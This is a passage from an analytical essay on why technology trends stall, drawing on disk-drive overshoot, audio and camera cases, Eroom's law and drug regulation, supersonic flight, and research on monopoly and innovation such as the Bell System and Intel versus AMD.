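Christensen charted the capacity that disk drives of a given diameter offered each year against the capacity that a typical buyer in a given market segment used, which he estimated from the disks in mid-priced computers. Mainframe buyers, for example, needed about 130 megabytes in 1974 and about 15% more each year, while the capacity of the average 14-inch drive grew by 22% a year.

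| Drive diameter | On sale from | First main use | Early capacity | What buyers of larger drives wanted then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 inches | 1978–80 | Minicomputers | 10–40 MB | 300–400 MB |
| 5.25 inches | 1980 | Desktop computers | 5–10 MB | 40–60 MB |
| 3.5 inches | 1984, in volume from 1987 | Portable computers | 10–20 MB | 40–60 MB |

Each new size of disk drive was worse on the measure existing buyers cared about. In 1981 a 5.25-inch drive cost about $200 per megabyte, compared with $50 for an 8-inch drive. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited the makers of small computers.

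The smaller drives then improved faster than the needs of the next segment up. If a drive starts with a share r of the capacity that a segment needs, and capacity grows at a rate s while the need grows at a rate d, it catches up after

t = ln(1/r) / ln((1 + s)/(1 + d))

years. With a quarter of the needed capacity, 50% growth in supply and 25% growth in need, that takes a little under eight years.

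By Christensen's figures, the average 3.5-inch drive had enough capacity for desktop buyers in 1988, when 5.25-inch drives already exceeded their needs by almost 300%. Desktop makers quickly switched to the 3.5-inch drive, although it still cost about 20% more per megabyte, because it let them build a computer that took up less of the desk. Christensen also estimated that around 1988 mainframe makers would pay $1.65 for one more megabyte but nothing extra for a smaller drive. Makers of portables would pay only $1.17 for the megabyte and would also pay for a smaller drive.

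Disk drive capacity did not stall, however. Overshoot led buyers to abandon the larger formats, while capacity kept growing in the smaller ones. Christensen was explaining which companies lose their market, so a forecaster has to ask separately whether the metric itself will stop improving.

### Why a better product can lose

Ron Adner grounded the idea in buyers' preferences in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002). In his model, buyers always prefer more performance but value each additional unit less than the last. Once they have plenty, differences in price matter more to them than differences in performance.

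A simple formula with this property is

V(q) = M · q / (q + h)

where V is what a buyer would pay for a drive of capacity q, M is the most the buyer would pay for any drive, and h is the capacity that is worth half of M. Take M = $990 and h = 20 megabytes. A larger drive costs $450, and a smaller one with a quarter of the capacity costs $300.

| | Larger drive, $450 | Smaller drive, $300 | Extra value of the larger drive | Buyer chooses |
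|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 MB, worth $660 | 10 MB, worth $330 | $330 | Larger |
| After both quadruple | 160 MB, worth $880 | 40 MB, worth $660 | $220 | Larger |
| After both quadruple again | 640 MB, worth $960 | 160 MB, worth $880 | $80 | Smaller |

The larger drive always has four times the capacity and costs $150 more. In the last row it costs far less per megabyte, $0.70 against $1.88, but the buyer still chooses the smaller drive because the extra 480 megabytes are worth only $80 to this buyer.

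A seller of the smaller drive may still stay out of the main market. *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (Adner and Zemsky, 2005) shows that the threat of disruption also depends on how many firms use each technology, the relative sizes of the market segments and whether firms can charge different segments different prices. A firm that earns a high margin in a small niche may not want to cut its price to win the larger segment if it has to charge everyone the same.

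### Audio formats

The compact disc, which went on sale in 1982, stores 44,100 samples a second for each of two channels, with 16 bits per sample, or 1,411 kilobits a second in all. The sampling theorem, which Claude Shannon published in 1949, implies that this sampling rate can reproduce any frequency up to 22 kilohertz, and few adults hear anything above 20. Sixteen bits also cover a range of about 96 decibels between the quietest and loudest sounds, more than listeners can use in most homes.

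Sony and Philips nevertheless introduced a higher-resolution successor, the Super Audio CD, in 1999, and a rival format, DVD-Audio, followed in 2000. In 2003 Apple opened its iTunes store and sold songs for 99 cents at 128 kilobits a second, an eleventh of a CD's rate. According to its shipment figures for 2005, the American recording industry sold about half a million discs in each of the two high-resolution formats and about 367 million single downloads.

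The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much listeners gave up, because compression mostly discards sounds that louder ones mask. Few listeners could have noticed what the better formats added. In 2007 Brad Meyer and David Moran reported a test in which they sometimes passed high-resolution recordings through a CD-standard converter. Listeners identified the version correctly in 276 of 554 trials, or 49.8%, no better than guessing. Joshua Reiss's 2016 review of 18 experiments found a small but real effect, with listeners correct 52.3% of the time.

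The quality of the formats most people bought therefore stalled in 1982, when the theory that could have supported a warning was already 33 years old. This overshoot was unusually predictable because the limit lies in human hearing, which is more fixed than most needs and doesn't change from one generation of products to the next.

### Camera pixels

Compact digital cameras went from about 2 million pixels in 2000 to 16 million in 2012, and manufacturers printed the number on the front of the camera. A standard 4-by-6-inch print at 300 pixels per inch uses 2.2 million pixels, an 8-by-10-inch print uses 7.2 million, and a 4K television shows 8.3 million. Detail along each side of the picture grows only with the square root of the pixel count, so going from 10 to 12 million pixels makes it about 10% finer.

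David Pogue, a columnist at The New York Times, published an early warning in February 2007. He printed one photograph as 16-by-24-inch posters at 5, 8 and 13 megapixels and asked passers-by to rank them. About 95% gave up, and only one person got the order right. Under the usual rule of 300 pixels per inch, a poster that size needs almost 35 million pixels, so the rule overestimated how much detail people could see.

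Adding pixels to a sensor of fixed size also makes each pixel smaller, so it collects less light and pictures taken in dim rooms are noisier. Canon's PowerShot G10 had 14.7 million pixels and sold for $499 in 2008. The G11 replaced it a year later at the same price with 10 million pixels, and Canon advertised its performance in low light. Sony's RX100 had 20.2 million pixels in 2012. The seventh version, in 2019, had 20.1 million and cost almost twice as much. Buyers were paying for a longer zoom, faster focusing and better video. Pixel counts in compact cameras stalled in about 2012, five years after Pogue's test.

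By then most people were taking pictures with phones, whose cameras had fewer pixels. Shipments of digital cameras fell from about 121 million in 2010 to under 8 million in 2023, according to the Japanese manufacturers' association. The buyers who left the market gave up picture quality for a camera they always carried, much as Christensen's account suggests.

Airline passengers made a comparable choice when they favoured lower fares over shorter flights.

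### Does the theory fit its own cases?

In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory of disruption on 77 cases that he and his co-author Michael Raynor had cited as examples of it. They interviewed and surveyed 79 industry experts about whether each case had four elements of the theory, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) reports that the established firms had been improving their products along a steady path, the first element, in 53 cases, but had overshot what customers needed, the second, in only 17, or 22%.

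*The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later first-hand account of the study, adds that in almost 40% of the cases the established firms lacked the capabilities to respond to the threat, and in almost 40% no disruptive entrant displaced them. The experts found that only seven cases, or 9%, fit all of the theory's premises and its prediction.

With 79 experts for 77 cases, most verdicts probably rest on one person's judgement, made years after the events. Digitopoly also notes that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. Still, Christensen and Raynor chose these cases themselves, so if overshoot were the usual way one product displaces another, it should appear in far more than 17 of them. Most of the 77 cases concern the fortunes of companies, so the count does not measure what share of stalled trends overshoot explains, but it suggests that customers often still want more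 of a quality when a rival arrives.

King had also tested the theory earlier. *Deflating Disruption Theory*, from the Tuck School of Business, mentions two articles he published with Chris Tucci in 1999 and 2001. Their work on disk drives found that experienced firms were more likely to enter a new market segment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that success in the old segment holds them back.

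The historian Jill Lepore argued in *The Disruption Machine* (2014), a New Yorker essay, that Christensen had handpicked his case studies, and she reexamined several of them. He presented the disk-drive maker Seagate as a typical victim, but it was still a leading company, as Slate (2014) notes in its summary of her argument. *DTACK REVISITED*, a 1995 computing column, puts Seagate's 1994 sales at $3.5 billion, but adds that Conner and Quantum, which had grown by selling smaller drives, sold $4.5 billion between them and took much of that from Seagate. Seagate bought Conner in 1996.

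Christensen called the essay "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*, and complained that Lepore had ignored later books in which he revised the theory. Raynor replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that years of criticism had helped the theory mature and that Lepore wanted to discredit it instead of correcting it. In December 2015 Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that people used the word "disruption" far too loosely, and that even Uber was not an example of it.

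That last reply is a fair criticism of people who use the term carelessly, but it doesn't answer King and Baatartogtokh, who took their cases from Christensen's own books. Lepore's criticism matters less for forecasting trends, because desktop buyers moved to 3.5-inch drives whether or not Seagate survived.

In *Is Technological Trajectory Disruptive?*, Takahashi, Shintaku and Ohkawa (2013) compared the versions of Christensen's disk-drive graph across his publications and found that its shape and vertical axis changed, so they doubted its reliability. The date when capacity overtakes demand depends on where the demand line is drawn, and demand is harder to measure than capacity. The disks that computer makers installed reflect that year's drive prices as well as users' needs.

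In 2011 Sood and Tellis followed their S-curve study with a direct test of disruption on 36 technologies in seven markets. They separately counted the cases where a new technology overtook the old one in performance, in the leading firm's market share, and in total sales. Technologies that started out worse than the dominant one were not cheaper, came from established firms as often as from newcomers, and rarely displaced the established firms. Cheap, inferior products do sometimes improve and win the market, but this evidence suggests that is not the normal pattern.

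### Signs that buyers have had enough

The most direct sign is a shrinking price premium for the better model. In the example of the two drives, the value of the extra capacity fell from $330 to $220 to $80, and an analyst could have seen the premium narrowing while the larger drive was still winning. But a premium can also shrink because costs fall or sellers compete, as happened in music streaming. In 2015 Tidal charged $19.99 a month for CD-quality sound and $9.99 for compressed sound. Amazon charged $5 extra for high quality in 2019, and in 2021 both Amazon and Apple began to include it at no extra charge. Listeners were not willing to pay much for it, but the cost of sending the extra data had also fallen and the two companies were competing for subscribers. Audio quality for subscribers rose as the premium disappeared.

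Longer replacement cycles are harder still to interpret, because people keep their old machines longer both when new ones improve more slowly and when buyers stop valuing the improvement. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said in 2016 that people who used to replace a PC about every four years were now waiting five or six. Their old machines may have been good enough, but single-core processor performance was also improving by only a few percent a year, which gave them less reason to upgrade.

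A shift in advertising to other qualities can also be a misleading sign that buyers have stopped valuing improvement. When Apple introduced the iPod in 2001, it promised a thousand songs in a pocket and said little about fidelity, and that emphasis matched what buyers wanted. In 2004 Intel replaced clock speeds with model numbers in its processor names because heat was limiting clock speeds, but someone who followed only the marketing would think buyers no longer valued faster clocks.

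To find out whether buyers no longer want improvement or just won't pay the old premium for it, a seller can offer the better version at the same price. If buyers choose it, they still want more. If they are indifferent, as most listeners were to high-resolution sound, or if the maker can profitably sell a version with less, as Canon did with fewer pixels, demand has probably reached its limit. The same signs would help show whether AI's buyers are saturated, but judging that requires spending data, which a later section covers.

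### When "good enough" was wrong

In 1993 The Christian Science Monitor's *Disk Advances Open Unlimited Horizons* reported that the average personal computer held 120 megabytes. IBM had just announced a 3.5-inch drive that held a gigabyte, about eight times as much. An analyst using Christensen's chart could have concluded that desktop buyers would soon have all the capacity they needed.

Disk capacity had grown by an average of about 30% a year over several decades, but it grew by 60% a year in the two years before the report because of new technologies and more demanding software. By 2003 an ordinary new PC came with 40 gigabytes or more, over 300 times the 1993 average, and owners filled their disks with music, photographs and video. These uses barely existed on home computers in 1993, partly because the disks were too small.

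The forecast of ever smaller drives was no more accurate. According to *DTACK REVISITED*, Christensen and his co-author Joseph Bower seemed to expect dramatic growth in the market for 1.8-inch drives, but the columnist doubted it. These drives sold modestly until the iPod created demand for them. Desktop computers kept using 3.5-inch drives, and by 2025 Seagate was selling 30-terabyte versions to data centres, whose owners have always wanted more capacity.

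Christensen made a similar prediction about processors in April 2002, when he and Michael Bass argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that chips were becoming faster than mainstream users needed and that makers would soon compete on customisation and speed of delivery. This was reasonable for people who only wrote letters and read email. But buyers in graphics, scientific computing and later AI took all the parallel computing power that chipmakers could supply, at steadily higher prices. Clock speed did stall two years after the article, though not because buyers were satisfied.

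Even extra camera pixels gained a new use. Apple kept its phones' main cameras at 12 million pixels from 2015, then moved to 48 million with the iPhone 14 Pro in 2022. The phone usually merges groups of four pixels to collect more light, and it can also crop the middle of the picture to imitate a zoom lens. Buyers who did not want larger pictures still wanted better photographs in the dark and closer shots of distant subjects.

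One group of buyers may also have enough while another wants more. In 2012 Apple sold a 15-inch MacBook Pro with a 500-gigabyte disk for $1,799 and another with 256 gigabytes of flash memory for $2,199. The more expensive one also had a much sharper screen, so the extra $400 wasn't only for the storage. Over the next few years, though, laptop buyers generally accepted half the capacity or less in exchange for the speed of flash. A chart of storage per laptop would have turned downward while data centres were buying larger drives than ever.

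## How far can regulation and safety requirements explain a stall?

For most of the period since 1950, drug companies have got fewer new medicines for each dollar they spent on research. In 2012 the equity analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues measured the decline. They found that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. As a formula,

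D(t) = D₀ · 2^(−t/9)

where D is the number of new drugs per billion dollars and t is the number of years since 1950. D falls by about 7.4% a year, or by a factor of about 100 over sixty years. The 2012 paper put the fall at about 80-fold, and a later essay by Scannell for the OECD put it at roughly a hundredfold.

Eroom's law describes a long decline in drug research productivity, with no earlier period of gains in the data. The yearly number of new drugs did stall after a postwar peak of 63 in 1959.

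### Four explanations

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes, and only one of them is regulation. Another, the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new blood pressure drug has to compete with good older drugs that now cost pennies, much as songwriters would struggle if the whole Beatles catalogue were free and nobody ever tired of it. This resembles performance overshoot, but a good drug for one disease does nothing for patients with another, so companies move on to harder diseases.

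The "cautious regulator" tightens its requirements after each drug scandal and rarely loosens them. Scannell now dislikes the name. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he tells Lubroth that regulators probably reflect what society wants, and that few people would accept the way doctors treated research patients in 1950.

Because drug research earned unusually high returns until about 2000, companies also tended to "throw money at" problems. They hired more staff and increased budgets, which raised costs without a matching rise in approvals.

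Finally, companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the rapid screening of huge numbers of compounds would raise a molecule's chance of working in people. Scannell and his colleagues called this the "basic research–brute force" bias. *When Quality Beats Quantity*, which Scannell co-wrote, supports this explanation with a model of how companies choose compounds. In the model, a drop of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients can cancel the benefit of screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. The best tests also tended to lead to good treatments, so researchers then had less use for those tests and were left with diseases they could not model well.

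All four causes predict a falling line, so the line can't show how much each contributed. Changes in the rules offer a better test.

### The 1962 drug amendments

A 1938 law required American companies to show that a new drug was safe, and let them sell it unless the FDA objected by a deadline. The Kefauver–Harris Amendments of October 1962 also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials, and removed the deadline. Greene and Podolsky (2012) trace today's system of phased clinical trials to the 1962 amendments.

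*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reports that drugs with a new active ingredient reached the American market at an average rate of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 drug amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948–62. It assumes that companies want more drugs on the market when patients buy more prescriptions and see doctors more often, and that each year companies close about two-thirds of the gap between the number of drugs they want and the number that exist. The model predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments and concluded that they cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs.

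The model reproduces the fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, but it has only 15 yearly observations behind it. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), raise a more serious objection. Anything else that changed around 1962 also ends up in Peltzman's shortfall. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had made doctors and companies more cautious. Toxicologists had better and more expensive tests, which careful companies would have used anyway. An FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued that researchers had already found many of the easier drugs. (*When Quality Beats Quantity* warns that this argument can be circular, since people often judge how hard the remaining discoveries are by how much research costs.)

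Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a comparison. British companies had the same science and the same scandal, but Britain didn't require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and introduced per million 1963 dollars of research.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
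| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, drug research productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the tighter American rules multiplied the cost of a new drug by 5.9/2.8, or about 2.1. Regression estimates range from 1.8 to 2.3. After Britain tightened its rules in 1971, its productivity fell by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.3 in the United States. In both periods, productivity fell more in the country that had just tightened its rules, which makes coincidence less likely.

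The comparison has weaknesses. The British figures before 1962 cover only two years. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the American law probably hurt them too, which would make the estimate of its effect too low.

A doubling of cost equals about one halving of productivity, and productivity halved between six and seven times from 1950 to 2010. On this estimate, the 1962 amendments explain roughly a sixth of the decline known as Eroom's law. A single rule change should produce one step in the data, so a sixty-year decline needs repeated tightening or some other cause. Productivity was also falling before the amendments. Grabowski and colleagues' estimates, which are imprecise for those years, imply a fall of about 10% a year from 1954 to 1960, under the 1938 law. Research productivity has fallen in semiconductors too, where no regulator has to approve a new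 chip, as a later section explains.

Published warnings of the stall came late. The earliest studies of rising development costs that Grabowski and colleagues cite date from 1970, eleven years after the peak in new drugs. The Cato Institute's 1979 article *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* says the "drug lag" had become obvious by the late 1960s, which was several years after it began.

### When the rules loosened

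The AIDS epidemic pushed the FDA to move faster. It approved the first HIV drug, AZT, in 1987, and in 1992 it adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure, such as a count of immune cells, and confirm the benefit to patients later. In 1996 the FDA approved the HIV drug indinavir in 42 days. It approved 53 new drugs that year, a record at the time.

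But HIV was an unusually favourable case, because new drugs had no cheap old ones to beat, and laboratory tests of whether a compound blocked the virus predicted fairly well what it would do in patients. In 1992 Congress also allowed the FDA to charge companies fees if the agency agreed to meet performance goals. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) cites research that found large benefits from the 1992 reforms and little cost in safety. The extra reviewers paid for by the fees also cleared a backlog of applications, which could raise the number of approvals only once.

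The FDA kept its faster procedures, but the decline resumed. In 2007 it approved 18 new drugs, about a third of the 1996 total, although the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending had more than doubled. This is strong evidence that regulation was not the main cause in those years.

Cancer drugs have received most of the accelerated approvals of recent decades, yet they are among the most expensive to develop. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* summarises a study of 63 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018, which estimated the median development cost at $985 million overall, $766 million for neurology drugs and $2.77 billion for cancer and immune drugs. The differences between fields are uncertain because the sample covers only 18% of the drugs approved in those years and comes mostly from small and mid-sized companies. Scannell suggests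 that high American prices for cancer drugs have attracted so much money that too many candidates compete for a few biological targets.

### After 2010

The 2012 paper used data up to 2010, when the decline seems to have stopped. Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues identified this change in an analysis published in 2020, which Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) discuss in *Journal Club*. The FDA's main drug centre approved an average of 22 new drugs a year from 2005 to 2009 and 49 a year from 2020 to 2024. It approved 46 in 2025.

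Accounts of what has happened since then conflict. *The endless frontier?* (2020), a study of more than 50,000 research projects from 1990 to 2017, reports rising productivity. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* says Scannell recently showed that the decline has continued steadily. But Scannell told Lubroth that approvals per dollar have "bumped around flat" since 2010, and his account deserves more weight because the measure is his own.

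The count of approvals may also overstate recent progress. Scannell points out that new drugs now have fewer eligible patients, and about half of recent approvals are for rare diseases. A company can test such a drug on fewer people, so part of the improvement may come from choosing diseases with cheaper trials. Ringel and his colleagues put more emphasis on better knowledge of disease and companies' greater willingness to drop weak candidates early.

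### Supersonic passenger flight

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, banned civil supersonic flight over land in April 1973 because of the sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976 at about twice the speed of sound. It retired in 2003, and airlines have flown slower ever since.

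The order of events suggests that the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land did not cause supersonic air travel to stall. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, three months before the ban took effect. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970 and the airlines may have expected it.

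Concorde's economics were poor even where it could fly at full speed. An aircraft in level flight needs thrust equal to its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. At cruising speed, that ratio was about 7 for Concorde and about 17 for a Boeing 747, so Concorde needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne. On an Atlantic crossing, it burned roughly as much fuel as a 747 carrying three or four times as many passengers. Supersonic flight over the ocean stayed legal, but only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought the plane, and just 14 entered service. The Soviet Union allowed its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, to fly overland between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but ended passenger service in 1978 after 55 flights.

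The ban probably did more harm to later designs. It limited speed instead of noise, so a manufacturer gained nothing by making the boom quieter. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with noise standards. NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to soften the boom to a thump, first flew that October. Boom Supersonic, an American company developing a new airliner, said in December that it would sell gas turbines based on its engine to power data centres and use the profits to help fund the plane. No supersonic airliner was in service in October 2026. If none appears in the next decade or two even where the rules allow one, cost will look like the main obstacle.

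Reactor construction costs rose steeply in the United States, rose less in France and fell in South Korea, according to a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. These differences suggest that national rules and building practices mattered as well as the technology.

Rule changes are most informative when little else changes. Generic drugs come close to meeting this condition because they copy medicines that doctors already know to be effective. Mulligan examined a 2017 reform in which the FDA gave priority to generics with few competitors. Approvals rose from 54 a month to 73, and prescription drug prices fell by 1.5% relative to other prices over two years, after rising by 3.7% in the previous two. The link between approvals and prices isn't simple, though, since prices fell faster in the following two years, when approvals had dropped back to 61 a month. The reform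 is also better evidence about competition than about the discovery of new drugs.

### Could anyone have seen the rules coming?

Accidents often lead to new rules, but the warning can be less than a year. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety, killed about a hundred Americans, and Congress passed a drug safety law the next year. American newspapers began covering thalidomide in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed amendments to that law in October.

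A forecaster in 1960 could have anticipated the likely content of the 1962 drug amendments, but not when Congress would adopt them. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on drug prices and exaggerated claims since 1959, though Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide. The requirement to prove effectiveness responded more to Kefauver's complaints than to the danger of thalidomide, which the FDA had kept off the American market under the old law. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that opposes much drug regulation, quotes researchers who say the new law would not have stopped thalidomide.

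Rules that don't follow a disaster usually come with more notice. The FAA produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, and according to a report published in 1965, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. The report came out eight years before the US banned civil supersonic flight over land and eleven years before Concorde entered service.

A crisis can also loosen rules, as AIDS did, and tighter rules don't always slow a trend. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and in 2007 Congress let the FDA require further safety studies after approval. A forecast that Eroom's law would speed up as a result would have failed within about three years, when approvals per dollar stopped falling.

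## Do monopolies and single buyers cause technologies to stagnate?

The 2017 reform of generic drugs aimed to lower prices by bringing in more sellers. Economists have long disagreed about whether more sellers also bring more invention. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with secure profits do much of the inventing, because they can use those profits to fund research and wait years for a return. In a crowded market, he argued, rivals soon copy an invention and compete its profits away. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm would, because part of the new profit only replaces profit it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect.

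### Arrow's replacement effect in numbers

Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of a product at a price of P dollars. Each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention would cut that to $50.

A monopolist using the old method does best by charging $80. It sells 20 units and earns $400. With the invention it would charge $75, sell 25 units and earn $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it.

Now suppose many competing firms use the old method. The price is $60 and nobody makes a profit. A firm that patents the invention can charge just under $60, sell 40 units and earn about $10 on each, or $400 in total. If the research costs $300, this firm will pay for it and the monopolist won't.

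The result reverses if an outsider might get the invention first. With costs of $50, the outsider would charge just under $60, take the whole market and earn $400, leaving the monopolist with nothing. The monopolist would earn $625 if it got the invention first, so it has a stronger reason than the outsider to do the research. This is called the pre-emption motive. Arrow's argument therefore applies best to a monopolist that can keep outsiders away.

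Both motives affected disk drive makers. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, fitted a model of forward-looking firms to the industry from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Established makers adopted the smaller drive later than newcomers, although the model implies that they could develop it more cheaply and had strong reasons to pre-empt rivals. Their reluctance to take sales from their own older drives explains at least 57% of the gap. The estimate in an earlier draft, Igami (2011), was 51%.

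These percentages depend on the model, because they come from simulating firms that ignore the effect on their older products. That effect is still a simpler explanation than Christensen's for why successful companies move late. The delay did little to slow the growth of disk capacity, because newcomers were free to make the new drives.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) tried to fit both arguments into one curve. They matched American patents to 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994, and gave more weight to patents that later ones cited often. They measured competition by c, which is 1 minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital. At c = 1, firms earn nothing beyond their costs. The fitted curve is

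patents ∝ e^(387.5c − 204.6c²)

Patenting peaks at a margin of about 5% (c ≈ 0.95). It is about 36% lower at a margin of 10% and about 44% lower at a margin of zero.

Their explanation depends on how close firms are in technology. When rivals are nearly even, competition cuts the profit they earn by standing still, so they innovate to escape it. When one firm leads, the laggards have little profit to lose, and competition mainly reduces what they would gain by catching up. In the model, industries with weak competition more often contain evenly matched firms, and industries with strong competition more often contain a leader and laggards. More competition therefore increases innovation up to a point, then reduces it.

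Innovation can also change the amount of competition, since a successful inventor may end up dominating its market. To separate the two effects, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by British privatisations, the European single market and monopoly investigations, which had little to do with invention. The curve barely changed. It had a similar shape when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

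Later work has weakened the finding. Juan Correa reported in 2012 that, in the original data, innovation rose with competition until a break in the early 1980s and had no clear relationship with it afterward. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship among listed American manufacturers. The relationship may differ between industries and periods, in which case no single curve would help a forecaster much in judging one technology.

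### The Bell System

In 1956 AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, owned or controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. The local companies bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric. The system also ran Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon solar cell in 1954. Bell is a very good example of Schumpeter's argument that monopoly power can encourage innovation.

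The same company also held inventions back. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman of Bell Labs built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T then ordered the laboratory to stop researching the technology, according to Communications of the ACM. Smithsonian Magazine, drawing on the historian Mark Clark, reports that the company feared people would use the telephone less if they thought they might be recorded. Tape answering machines did not reach the American market until 1953. AT&T could not stop magnetic recording elsewhere, and the German company AEG showed a tape recorder in public in 1935.

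How much invention the monopoly prevented is hard to measure, but two court settlements provide some evidence. The first, in 1956, required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge and barred it from industries other than telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) examines the 7,820 patents this opened up, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited them 17% more often than they otherwise would have. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from large, old companies by only about 6%.

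The whole gain came from outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, a newcomer could now use Bell's technology but still had nobody to sell to, because the Bell companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. The final version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) reports the same contrast.

The second settlement separated the local telephone companies from the rest of the Bell System in January 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, by Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), compares patenting in Bell's fields with patenting in similar fields where Bell was not active. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the similar fields (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). Bell's own patents fell by about 24%, but its number of top inventions did not. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment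 purchases dropped from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

Patents are a noisy measure of progress, and the comparison fields can't be perfect matches. But the two results are consistent, since opening the market increased innovation in telephone equipment, while opening the patents had not. They also suggest that the monopoly slowed telecommunications without stopping it. The 19% rise in patents after the breakup implies that inventors had been producing about five-sixths as many as they could have.

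### Intel with and without a rival

Intel and AMD make nearly all the main processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, modeled the companies' rivalry using data from 1993 to 2004. When they removed AMD from the model, Intel's processors improved 4.2% faster.

The reason is that processors last. An owner of a working chip buys another only if the new one is much better, so Intel's new chips compete with the ones it has already sold. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. A monopolist has to keep improving its chips to sell these upgrades, and it can charge buyers for most of the improvement. With a rival in the market, price competition reduces what each firm earns from an improvement, and each firm can partly copy the other.

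| In the model | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in quality per quarter | 0.599 | 0.624 |
| Industry research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Average improvement when a buyer upgrades | 261% | 410% |

After ten years the monopolist would be only about five months of progress ahead, despite spending twice as much on research. Buyers would pay prices 50% higher and be worse off by about $12 billion a year. But if enough customers were buying their first computer, Intel alone would innovate less than the pair, because its sales would depend less on upgrades.

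Later events provide a rough test. AMD fell far behind after Intel introduced new designs in 2006, but it stayed in the market and became competitive again with its Ryzen processors in March 2017. The table shows leading processors from each company's mainstream desktop line.

| Launch | Processor | Cores | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Intel Core 2 Quad Q6600 | 4 | $851 |
| January 2011 | Intel Core i7-2600K | 4 | $317 |
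| January 2017 | Intel Core i7-7700K | 4 | $339 |
| March 2017 | AMD Ryzen 7 1800X | 8 | $499 |
| October 2017 | Intel Core i7-8700K | 6 | $359 |
| October 2018 | Intel Core i9-9900K | 8 | $488 |

Intel kept this line at four cores for ten years, then doubled the number within two years of AMD's return. It already sold chips with more cores, but in a more expensive line, where an eight-core chip cost $1,089 in 2016. This looks like strong evidence against the model's prediction, particularly because sales of personal computers had been falling since 2011 and Intel badly needed customers to upgrade.

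Some of Intel's stagnation has other explanations. Few desktop programs could use more than four cores, so most buyers would have gained little from extra ones. Intel's next manufacturing process was due around 2016 but did not reach high volume until 2019 because of an engineering failure, even though the company was spending heavily on research ($12.7 billion in 2016, up from $5.9 billion in 2006). Before Ryzen went on sale, leaked plans had also included a six-core mainstream chip for 2018. AMD probably hurried Intel and lowered the price of extra cores, but we can't conclude from the record that Intel would otherwise have stayed at four.

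### When there is only one buyer

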